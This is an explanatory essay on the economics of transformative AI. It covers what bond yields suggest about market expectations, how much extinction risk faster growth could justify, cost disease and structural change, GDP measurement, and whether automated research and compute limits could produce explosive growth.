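Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that AI raises annual growth to 15 percent for the next thirty years, and a 90 percent chance that growth is 2 percent. With θ = 1 percent and η = 2, a safe thirty-year bond then yields about 5.4 percent, compared with 5 percent if 2 percent growth were certain. Expected growth is 3.3 percent, which would imply a yield of 7.6 percent if it were certain. The yield is lower because people in the AI scenario would be so rich that the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to them, so investors value the bond almost entirely for its payout in the other scenario. Even a 50 percent chance of 15 percent growth would raise the yield only to 7.3 percent. Low rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors do not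 confidently expect explosive growth, but only weak evidence that they rule it out.

Other objections concern utility. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally leaves marginal utility unchanged, so interest rates do not respond. New products can also keep marginal utility high as people get richer. Nicholas Decker argues in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) that growth comes partly from better goods, which could lower rates.

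The safe interest rate also depends on who buys the bonds. Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI automates most human labour and people differ in what they own. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. If the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little from AI, their consumption may stagnate or fall, and the g in their Euler equation is the growth of their own consumption rather than the economy's.

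In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases for which the date moved closer, and showed no significant change around the other 13.

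The paper tests whether this could be chance by repeating the calculation with thousands of sets of random dates. With windows of 15 trading days either side of a release, and after correcting for testing many bonds at once, the p-value for all releases was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme about 4 percent of the time. With 30-day windows it was 0.13. For the 17 "faster" releases, the p-values were 0.007 with 15-day windows and 0.04 with 30-day windows. The pattern remained after controlling for economic news, but thirty releases is a small sample, and their windows overlap.

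Under the simple rule, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity. With η = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe as a reaction to good news about AI.

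Maresca's is one of several other explanations for how growth expectations could rise while yields fall. AI might also enrich wealthy households, who save more of their income and so bid up the price of safe assets. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, whose *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* sets out the puzzle, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against this. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates the puzzle further by finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

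Company spending suggests faster growth than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025, a sum forecast to double in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their managers, at least, seem to expect very fast growth.

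### Can saving fall fast enough to stop an acceleration?

Models of accelerating growth often fix the saving rate, as Solow did. But people who expect to be vastly richer might stop saving, and then the machines that drive the growth would never get built. Trammell and Korinek use the Euler equation to show that this effect on saving cannot prevent the acceleration as long as η has an upper limit.

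They take the case in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Ignoring wear, the interest rate must equal A, because anyone can invest in machines and earn that return. Consumption then grows at the rate

g = (A − θ)/η.

If A keeps rising, g also keeps rising for any fixed η, though more slowly when η is higher. Suppose A starts at 10 percent and grows by 2 percent a year, with θ = 1 percent and η = 2. Consumption grows by 4.5 percent a year at first, 9.6 percent after 35 years and 19.8 percent after 70. With η = 10, these rates are 0.9, 1.9 and 4.0 percent. Consumption can grow this fast only if people keep investing enough to sustain it.

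The acceleration stops only if η rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. If η rose in proportion to consumption, growth in this example would settle at 2 percent, the growth rate of A. People with such a high η would be close to having all they want. Data on today's incomes can't rule this out, because nobody has observed how people a thousand times richer would behave.

The proof also requires the sum of utility to be finite. If η is above 1, the sum is finite because utility has an upper limit. If utility is logarithmic, ln c eventually grows as fast as A, so the sum is finite only if θ exceeds the growth rate of A, which it doesn't in this example. If η is below 1, no constant θ is high enough to make the sum finite, and a household could always do better by postponing its consumption a little longer.

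### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The upper limit on utility matters even more when growth comes with a chance of catastrophe. When η is above 1, c^(1−η)/(1−η) is negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows. Economists add a constant ū to give life a higher utility than death, which counts as zero, and ū becomes the upper limit on utility in any year. With η = 2, utility is ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1 and ū is 7, people have a utility of 6 now. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, while death would reduce it to 0.

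*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) uses this to ask when a society should stop using a dangerous AI. In its first model, each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, v = u(c)/(c × u′(c)), where u′(c) is marginal utility. For the average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. Measured in years of consumption, another year of AI use brings an expected loss of 0.01v and a gain of 0.1, so society should continue until v reaches 10.

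With logarithmic utility, v is ū + ln c. For v to rise from 6 to 10, ln c must rise by 4, which is a 55-fold increase in consumption. This takes 40 years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 33 percent. With η = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption is 57 percent higher. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. With η = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, society should never start, whatever η is, because the threshold for v would be 5 and v starts at 6. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

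The answer also depends on income. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept some use of the AI even at a 2 percent annual risk. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse it even at 1 percent.

In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that is worth taking.

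| η | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth, and death rate halves | Infinite consumption, and death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With η = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10 percent growth. Compared with staying at today's consumption for ever, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to its upper limit of 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting future utility, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen. The upper limit does not apply to the utility gained from longer lives.

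The choice of η therefore largely determines how much risk is acceptable, and the evidence for it comes from small changes near today's consumption. If η were 0.53, the average from Chow and colleagues' regressions, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and prefers values above 1. He leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, and he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would accept less risk than the table allows.

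Discounting the future less makes society more cautious if AI raises only consumption. With η = 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the sum of utility is close to diverging. After allowing for births and deaths, the effective discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so the future counts for eleven times as much with AI. Much of the effect comes from the population growing faster forever when fewer people die. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births and does not discount at all, and doubling life expectancy then justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

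## Utility over many goods: why cheap goods can lose importance

In the models so far, households consume a single good, so a technology that makes production cheaper makes everything cheaper. AI may instead make software, translation and legal advice very cheap while haircuts cost as much as before. The effect on growth then depends on whether people spend a larger or smaller share of their income on the goods that became cheap.

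### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows at a constant rate in the first but hardly grows in the second, because customers there are buying the labour itself. For example, a half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not want it played faster.

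Because workers can change jobs, wages in the two sectors rise together. If factory productivity and wages both grow by 2 percent a year, the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same, while the labour cost of a concert rises 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The name is a little misleading, since an hour's wage still buys as much live music as before, and more air conditioners. For this reason, a Mercatus Center study of 139 industries describes some of these price rises as a sign of success.

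Baumol considered two ways customers might react. If they keep spending the same fraction of their income on each good, employment in the two sectors doesn't change, and the number of concerts per air conditioner falls towards zero. If they keep buying concerts and air conditioners in the same ratio, workers have to move from factories to concert halls. If workers are evenly split at first, 73 percent of all workers are in concert halls after 50 years and 88 percent after 100. Output growth falls from 1 percent a year at first to 0.54 percent after 50 years and 0.24 percent after 100.

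### When one of two goods gets cheap

These two reactions are the cases σ = 1 and σ = 0 of a CES utility function, which Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz made popular in 1977:

U = [ax^ρ + (1 − a)y^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ as before.

Here x and y are quantities of two goods. The rule for the income shares of machines and workers carries over to spending: a good that gets cheaper loses share if σ is below 1 and gains it if σ is above 1. In full,

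spending on x / spending on y = (a/(1 − a))^σ × (price of x / price of y)^(1−σ).

Suppose a consumer has an income of 100, both prices are 1 and a is 0.5, so she buys 50 units of each good. Then the price of x falls by 90 percent, to 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the spending ratio becomes 0.1^0.5, or 0.32, and x's share of spending drops to 0.32/1.32, or 24 percent. She now buys 240 units of x and 76 of y, which raises U from 50 to 115. The table also shows the effect of a further 90 percent fall in the price of x.

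| σ | Share of spending on x: after one fall | After two falls | Utility, relative to the start: after one fall | After two falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 91% | 99% | 5.5 | 50.5 |

Doubling both quantities doubles U in this function, so a figure of 2.3 means the consumer is as well off as if her income had been multiplied by 2.3 at the old prices. With σ = 0.5, part of her gain comes from spending money she no longer needs for x on more y, whose price has not changed. Even if x became free, she could afford only 100 units of y, and her utility could not rise more than fourfold. Her utility has no such limit with σ = 1 or σ = 2.

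### Steady growth while sectors rise and fall

Baumol concluded that an economy that keeps its sectors' outputs in proportion will eventually stop growing, but he left capital out of his model for simplicity. In *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (2004, published 2007), Ngai and Pissarides included capital and found that growth can continue at a constant rate.

If two sectors share a Cobb–Douglas production function but TFP grows 2 percentage points more slowly in one, that sector's relative price rises by 2 percent a year. With σ = 0.5, spending and employment in the slower sector then rise by 1 percent a year relative to the other. Economists call these shifts structural change. A sector with intermediate productivity growth can first gain workers and later lose them, as manufacturing did in many rich countries.

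Manufacturing makes all the capital in the model, so the pace of accumulation depends only on manufacturing TFP. If manufacturing TFP grows by 2 percent a year and capital's exponent is 0.4, capital and output per person grow by 2/0.6, or 3.3 percent. Workers in stagnant sectors also get more capital, so even if a sector with no TFP growth eventually supplied nearly all consumption, consumption per person would still grow by 0.4 × 3.3, or 1.3 percent a year.

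The 3.3 percent is constant because the model measures output in units of the manufactured good. If output is measured using an average of all prices, growth slows a little as the slow sectors gain weight, but Ngai and Pissarides found the two measures of American income per person since 1929 almost indistinguishable. Exactly balanced growth also requires logarithmic utility (η = 1). The interest rate in terms of consumption goods drifts as their prices change, and this drift leaves the saving rate unchanged only when η = 1. With other values of η, the growth rate varies, but much less than employment does.

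### Price effects and income effects

The CES function assumes that preferences are homothetic, meaning that a richer person facing the same prices buys the same mix of goods in larger quantities. But richer people spend a smaller fraction of their income on food. Spending may therefore shift towards services because they become more expensive, because people become richer, or both.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, published in 2021, use a function that separates the two causes. They define utility U as the number that makes

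w₁^(1/σ) × (c₁/U^e₁)^ρ + w₂^(1/σ) × (c₂/U^e₂)^ρ + … = 1,

where each good has a quantity c, a weight w and an income parameter e. If every e equals 1, this is the ordinary CES function. A good with a higher e gains spending share as people get richer, provided σ is below 1. Relative to manufactured goods, whose e they set to 1, spending on services grows at the rate

(1 − σ) × [growth of relative price + (e − 1) × growth of real consumption].

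Using American household surveys from 1999 to 2010, they estimated σ at 0.26 and e for services at 1.65. If services become 1 percent more expensive each year and real consumption grows by 2 percent, relative spending on services grows by about 1.7 percent a year, with 0.7 points from prices and 1 point from income. When the average household raises its total spending by 10 percent, it spends 3.7 percent more on food at home, 8.3 percent more on manufactured goods and 12 percent more on services.

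Comin and colleagues estimate σ at 0.57 for 39 countries since the Second World War, with a wide margin of error. They attribute more than 73 percent of the within-country employment shifts predicted by their model to income effects. Ngai and Pissarides had explained such shifts by prices alone. With σ below 1 and no income effects, people should buy fewer services relative to goods as services become more expensive, even though they spend a larger share of their income on services. Historically, the relative quantity of services and their share of spending have tended to rise together, which is hard to explain without income effects. Earlier studies found a larger role for prices, partly because they used utility functions in which income effects fade as people get richer.

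So if AI made everyone richer, spending would probably move towards whatever richer people want more of, even if AI cheapened every good equally.

### Is spending shifting towards information goods?

Jones observes that someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published 2021), Nordhaus tested whether demand for information goods is elastic enough for them to dominate the economy. If σ between these goods and everything else is above 1, their share of spending rises as they get cheaper, and consumption growth rises towards the growth rate of the information sector. Nordhaus calls this "growth euphoria", the reverse of the cost disease. Overall growth is an average of the sectors' growth rates, so it cannot exceed the rate of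 the fastest-growing sector. Consumer demand alone therefore cannot produce explosive growth.

The shift could also be very slow. In one of Nordhaus's examples, σ is 1.25, computers get 10 percent cheaper every year, and they start at 2 percent of spending. After ten years they reach 2.6 percent, which adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. If prices kept falling at that rate, computers would take about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

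Nordhaus tested this by comparing changes in spending shares with changes in relative prices across 89 categories of American consumption. In a CES model, a 1 percent higher relative price raises relative spending by 1 − σ percent. He estimated this increase at 0.44 percent for 1929 to 2012, which implies a σ of about 0.56. Pooling four shorter periods gave 0.19 percent, or a σ of 0.81. Goods that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share, which slowed consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

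The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. For 1990 to 2013, when information technology spread fastest, the estimate was −0.17, which would put σ at 1.17 but is too imprecise to rule out 1. The test also assumes that income effects are unrelated to price changes. But services have tended to become more expensive and also to gain share as people get richer, so the test may count some of the income effect as a price effect and make σ look too low.

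Information goods show no consistent relationship between falling prices and share of spending. Between 1990 and 2012, the relative price of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year and its share of spending rose by 4.7 percent a year. Video equipment got 11 percent cheaper each year and lost share. Internet access gained share fastest, but it was a new product in 1990 and would have spread even at constant prices.

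These data end about ten years before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of American GDP in 2024, but this figure leaves out much of what consumers spend on information.

### Services that people want from people

People may keep paying for some services because a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek's review lists childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI as candidates. In the two-good table, let x be everything that machines make and y everything that customers want from a human. If the price of x falls by 90 percent twice, human providers receive 91 percent of all spending when σ is 0.5, but only 1 percent when σ is 2.

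The low values of σ between food, manufactured goods and services don't show which case applies. They come from decades when nearly every service needed human labour, so they can't separate demand for lessons from demand for human teachers. The answer depends on how readily people would replace a human teacher with a machine. Ngai and Pissarides remark that σ can easily exceed 1 between close alternatives such as typewriters and word processors.

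Baumol described cases of both kinds. College teaching took a growing share of income as it became more expensive, because students had no good substitute for a degree. Hand-made pottery and made-to-measure clothes shrank to a small luxury trade once factories offered cheap alternatives. AI could move teaching from the first group to the second.

Even if people keep buying a good, spending on it may become a small share of their income. Trammell and Korinek point out that spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since engines replaced them in most uses. Suppose human-provided services start at half of all income, and spending on them grows by 2 percent a year while total income grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, people spend 81 percent more on these services, but the share of income they spend on them has fallen to 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek think economic theory cannot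 predict the relative price of such services.

### How GDP counts goods whose prices collapse

Growth in real GDP is roughly the average growth in the quantities of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. When a price falls sharply, the result depends on which year's prices are used for the weights. In the example with σ = 0.5, the consumer goes from 50 units of each good to 240 of x and 76 of y. At the old prices, her consumption grows by a factor of 3.2, because each unit of x counts as much as a unit of y. At the new prices it grows by a factor of only 1.8, while the true gain is a factor of 2.3.

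American statisticians reduce this problem by updating the weights every year and linking the annual growth rates. If the price of x fell gradually, this chained index would show almost exactly the true gain, but it would also show growth slowing. If each 90 percent fall took ten years, consumption would grow by 8.7 percent a year in the first decade and 3.7 percent in the second, even though technology improved at the same pace throughout. The slowdown is real, because a further fall in the price of x matters less to someone who already spends little on it. With σ = 2, growth would instead rise from 18.6 to 24.8 percent a year.

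Measured growth diverges from welfare when statisticians get prices wrong or have no price to record. New products and quality improvements both make prices hard to measure. Nordhaus cites an estimate that adding mobile phones late to the American price index led statisticians to understate growth in telecommunications services by about 2 percentage points a year for a decade. As of 2016, the index also made no explicit adjustment for better phones.

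Nordhaus argues that such errors matter mainly for goods that consumers buy. If statisticians underrate improvements in the software an airline uses, the missing improvement shows up as higher productivity in airlines. Consumers bought only 23 percent of information technology in 2002, and these purchases were about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in these goods by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points. (Nordhaus's draft says 0.025, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) This is small compared with the growth rates some forecasters expect from AI, but it is an eighth of ordinary American growth.

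Free services have no price. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that GDP misses most of the value of digital goods. Kurzweil cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States, while its users' time there was worth $230 billion even at the minimum wage. The essay doubts that academic economists take this method seriously, and suggests that extra computing power may be worth less and less to people who already have plenty. However, measured consumption may well fall if a free AI tutor replaces a paid human one, even if the student learns more. The essay warns that governments could not count on such gains to pay their debts, because free services generate little taxable income.

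## Technology as the output of research, 1986 to the present

Solow's model takes the pace of technical progress as given, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over research. That requires a model of what causes technical progress. In the first such models, better technology was a by-product of investment.

### Growth from capital alone

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, trace this line of work to Kenneth Arrow, who emphasised learning by doing in 1962, and to Paul Romer's work of 1986 on knowledge that many firms can share. Suppose that firms learn by installing new machines, that other firms copy what they learn, and that the productivity of labour B therefore rises in proportion to the capital stock. With a fixed workforce and Cobb–Douglas production, output is then proportional to K^α × K^(1−α), where α is capital's exponent.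 The exponents add up to one, so

Y = AK,

where A is a constant, the output of one unit of capital. Economists call this the AK model. Each firm still faces diminishing returns to its own machines, but the economy as a whole does not.

Unlike in Solow's model, output per unit of capital stays at A however much capital accumulates, so capital and output grow at the rate sA − δ forever. In the American example, capital is worth 3.5 years' output, which makes A about 0.286. Saving 24.5 percent of output gives growth of 0.07 − 0.05, or 2 percent a year. Raising the saving rate to 29.4 percent would permanently raise growth to 3.4 percent. After fifty years, output would be twice what it would have been without the change, compared with 11 percent higher in Solow's model.

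The result holds only if returns to capital are exactly constant. If α is 0.4 and B rises by only 0.9 percent for each 1 percent of extra capital, the total exponent on capital is 0.94 and growth eventually stops. If B rises by 1.1 percent, the exponent is 1.06 and output can become infinite in finite time. The AK formula also describes an economy in which machines can do all the work, where returns are constant without B having to rise exactly in proportion to capital.

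### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Romer's 1990 model made technology the product of deliberate research. It starts from a difference between ideas and other inputs. Only one driver at a time can use a lorry, but every factory in the world can use the same chemical formula simultaneously. Economists call such goods nonrival. With Z for the stock of ideas,

Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α).

Doubling machines and workers doubles output, because the added machines and workers can use the existing ideas. If ideas double too, output quadruples. Production therefore has increasing returns to machines, workers and ideas together.

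Under perfect competition, machines and workers earn their marginal products, which add up to all of output, so nothing is left to pay inventors. The marginal product of an idea is Y/Z, so paying for all Z ideas in the same way would cost another Y, bringing the total to twice what the economy produces. In Romer's solution, inventors get a temporary or permanent monopoly, through patents for example, so that they can charge more than the cost of production and recover their research spending.

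In his model, the growth rate of Z is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers can therefore sustain growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

### Jones's objection

Charles Jones pointed out in *R&D-based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of researchers had multiplied while growth had stayed roughly flat. He amended the law to

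growth of Z = c × Z^(−β) × R^λ,

where R is research labour and c is a constant. If β is positive, ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. Romer's version is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. With β = 3 and λ = 1, keeping growth steady while Z doubles takes eight times as many researchers.

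For Z to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side must be constant. By the rules for growth rates, λ times the growth of R must then equal β times the growth of Z, so

growth of Z = (λ/β) × growth of R.

Research can employ a rising share of the workforce for a while, but the share cannot pass 100 percent. In the long run, then, R grows only as fast as the population, and

long-run growth of Z = (λ/β) × population growth.

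Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People produce the technology, but subsidies for research change only its level, not its long-run growth rate. If λ/β is a third, permanently doubling the share of workers in research eventually makes Z about 26 percent higher than it would have been.

Le Van and colleagues show that an economy may not approach this path smoothly. In their version, old knowledge also becomes obsolete. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, an unusually inventive period can leave so little to discover that knowledge becomes obsolete faster than research replaces it. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discovery becomes easy again, and the economy alternates between high and low innovation. They chose the parameters to stress-test the theory, so the cycles are possible in the model but aren't meant to describe any actual economy.

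### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that spending on laboratories and equipment counts too. They measured it for the American economy as a whole and for cases such as computer chips, crop yields and medicine.

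Across the whole economy, the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by about 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Under Romer's law, that increase in researchers would have raised growth from 2 percent to 46 percent. Growth instead fell by somewhat less than half.

If technology grows about a third as fast as research effort, λ/β is about 1/3, the estimate that Trammell and Korinek take from the study. In the American example, TFP grows by 1 percent a year but the labour force by only 0.33 percent. At that ratio, if the share of workers in research stopped rising, TFP growth would eventually fall to 0.11 percent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the growth rate would take about 40 years to halve.

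Computer chips are a more encouraging case. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density grew by about 35 percent a year, while research effort grew by only about 7 percent, so λ/β was about 5. Trammell and Korinek caution that this estimate assumes chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research drew in a larger share of the population, so headcounts overstate the growth of research effort. After correcting for this, they estimate that λ/β for the economy is about 3/5. The correction is especially relevant to AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model without any decline in quality.

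### The case for growth with a fixed population

Some economists interpret the same record differently, because the study by Bloom and his co-authors identifies only the ratio λ/β, not each parameter separately. Growth would also stay steady as the number of researchers rose if β and λ were both close to zero. Ideas would then get barely harder to find, and extra researchers would add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. A fixed population could sustain growth, but adding researchers could not raise the growth rate above a ceiling.

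If a shortage of researchers limits growth, using AI to automate research would relieve it, but if growth is already close to a ceiling, automation would add little. Trammell and Korinek note that the ceiling might rise with technology, since faster computers would shorten some experiments, but nobody knows how much it would rise.

Incentives could also keep growth from exploding. An inventor profits only until someone else invents something better. If inventions arrived ever faster, each monopoly would last a shorter time, and firms would stop paying for research. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which every invention needs one step that machines can do and a second that only people can do. Speeding up the first step shortens the monopoly that rewards the second, so automation can reduce growth. This limit applies to research done for profit, and a government could avoid it by paying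 for research directly.

### When capital does the research

Suppose that machines do some or all of the research, and that capital's exponent in research is ξ (xi). With a fixed population,

Y ∝ Z × K^α,

growth of Z ∝ Z^(−β) × K^ξ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If people save a constant fraction of output, capital stays roughly in proportion to output, so K ∝ Z × K^α. Dividing both sides by K^α gives K^(1−α) ∝ Z, or

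K ∝ Z^(1/(1−α)).

Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. The exponent 1/(1−α) adds up all these rounds. Putting this into the research equation gives

growth of Z ∝ Z^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Technology, capital and output therefore reach infinity in finite time if

ξ/(1−α) > β.

The left side is the strength of the feedback from technology through capital to research, and the right side is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Growth is exponential if the two are equal and slows if the left side is smaller.

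With α = 0.4 and ξ = 1, the left side is 1.67. The table shows the growth rate of Z for two values of β when Z starts out growing by 3 percent a year.

| Years | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 25 | 6% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 15% | 1.2% |
| 50 | Infinite | 1.0% |

In the first case the exponent on Z is 0.67, and the growth rate after t years is 3/(1 − 0.02t) percent. In the second the exponent is −1.33, and the growth rate is 3/(1 + 0.04t) percent. Both columns assume that capital keeps up with output. In a full simulation capital would lag behind as growth accelerated, which would delay the explosion but not prevent it. The original proof by Aghion and colleagues contains an error, which Jones marks in his corrected copy. He refers readers to correct proofs by Trammell and by the language model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

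An explosion can occur without complete automation. If ξ and α are both one half, the left side is 1, which is enough for any β below 1. But for the economy as a whole, current values are far from the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses labour's share of research spending, about 70 percent, as a guide to labour's exponent in research. That leaves about 0.3 for capital, so the left side is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, while β is about 3 when λ is 1.

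If machines took over research completely, ξ would rise to λ, and the condition would become λ/β > 1 − α. With α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6. The estimate of 1/3 is well below the threshold, Ekerdt and Wu's 3/5 equals it, and the figure for chips is far above it. With λ/β at 1/3, automating research would make growth explosive only if α also rose above two thirds, so machines would have to do much more of the ordinary work as well. As α approaches 1, the condition holds for any positive ξ.

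Automated research could still matter a great deal below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is about as many as there are human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. Even with λ/β at 1/3, a 64-fold rise in research effort would eventually make Z four times as high as otherwise, and much of that gain would come in a burst of rapid growth.

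AI might also change the parameters. One large system may share findings internally better than thousands of separate people can, which would raise λ. A system that can draw on more existing ideas at once may find useful combinations that people miss, which would lower β. Aghion and colleagues counter that if easy discoveries are running out, AI that is better at searching would still face the same shortage. Some progress may depend on data from ordinary economic activity, which virtual researchers cannot speed up by themselves.

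A model with a single Z leaves out the differences between fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research in several sectors that benefit from each other's discoveries in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. The feedback between sectors, and from output to research budgets, makes up for diminishing returns within each sector.

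### Can researchers replace computing power?

The Cobb–Douglas research function assumes an elasticity of 1 between inputs, which is doubtful for AI research. Developers need people or AI systems to think of improvements and computing power ("compute") to test them. AI could increase the supply of research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. If σ between compute and research labour is below 1, the available compute would cap research output even with unlimited automated researchers, as in the earlier example of capital with a fixed workforce.

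Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which software improvements lead to explosive growth if compute is fixed and AI can replace human researchers perfectly. When σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β. When σ is 1, λ times labour's exponent must exceed β. When σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

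They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared each company's compute per researcher with the ratio of its wages to the price of compute. The main estimate was 2.58, which means that companies use six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price of compute halves. By this measure, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

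A second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so the input is research compute divided by the compute needed to train such a model. The estimated σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

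The same history can produce both results. Suppose the relative price of compute halves, while compute per researcher and the size of a leading model both rise sixfold. In terms of raw compute, companies responded strongly to the lower price. But if each experiment now needs six times as much compute, it costs three times as much, and each researcher can run only as many as before. When the input is measured in experiments, companies therefore appear to have no substitute for it, because they keep buying the same number at the higher price.

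The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This keeps the number of large experiments the same every year, which probably explains much of the estimate near zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Headcounts also include staff outside research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

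| Data used | σ, using raw compute | σ, using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all these checks. But the estimate in the last row falls to 0.89, and under their conditions an elasticity below 1 would rule out a software explosion unless ideas were getting easier to find.

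Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey might need to cover larger increases. If labour and compute start with equal shares, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33 percent when σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent when σ is 2, a difference few managers could judge. With ten times the researchers, the increases are 82 percent and 333 percent.

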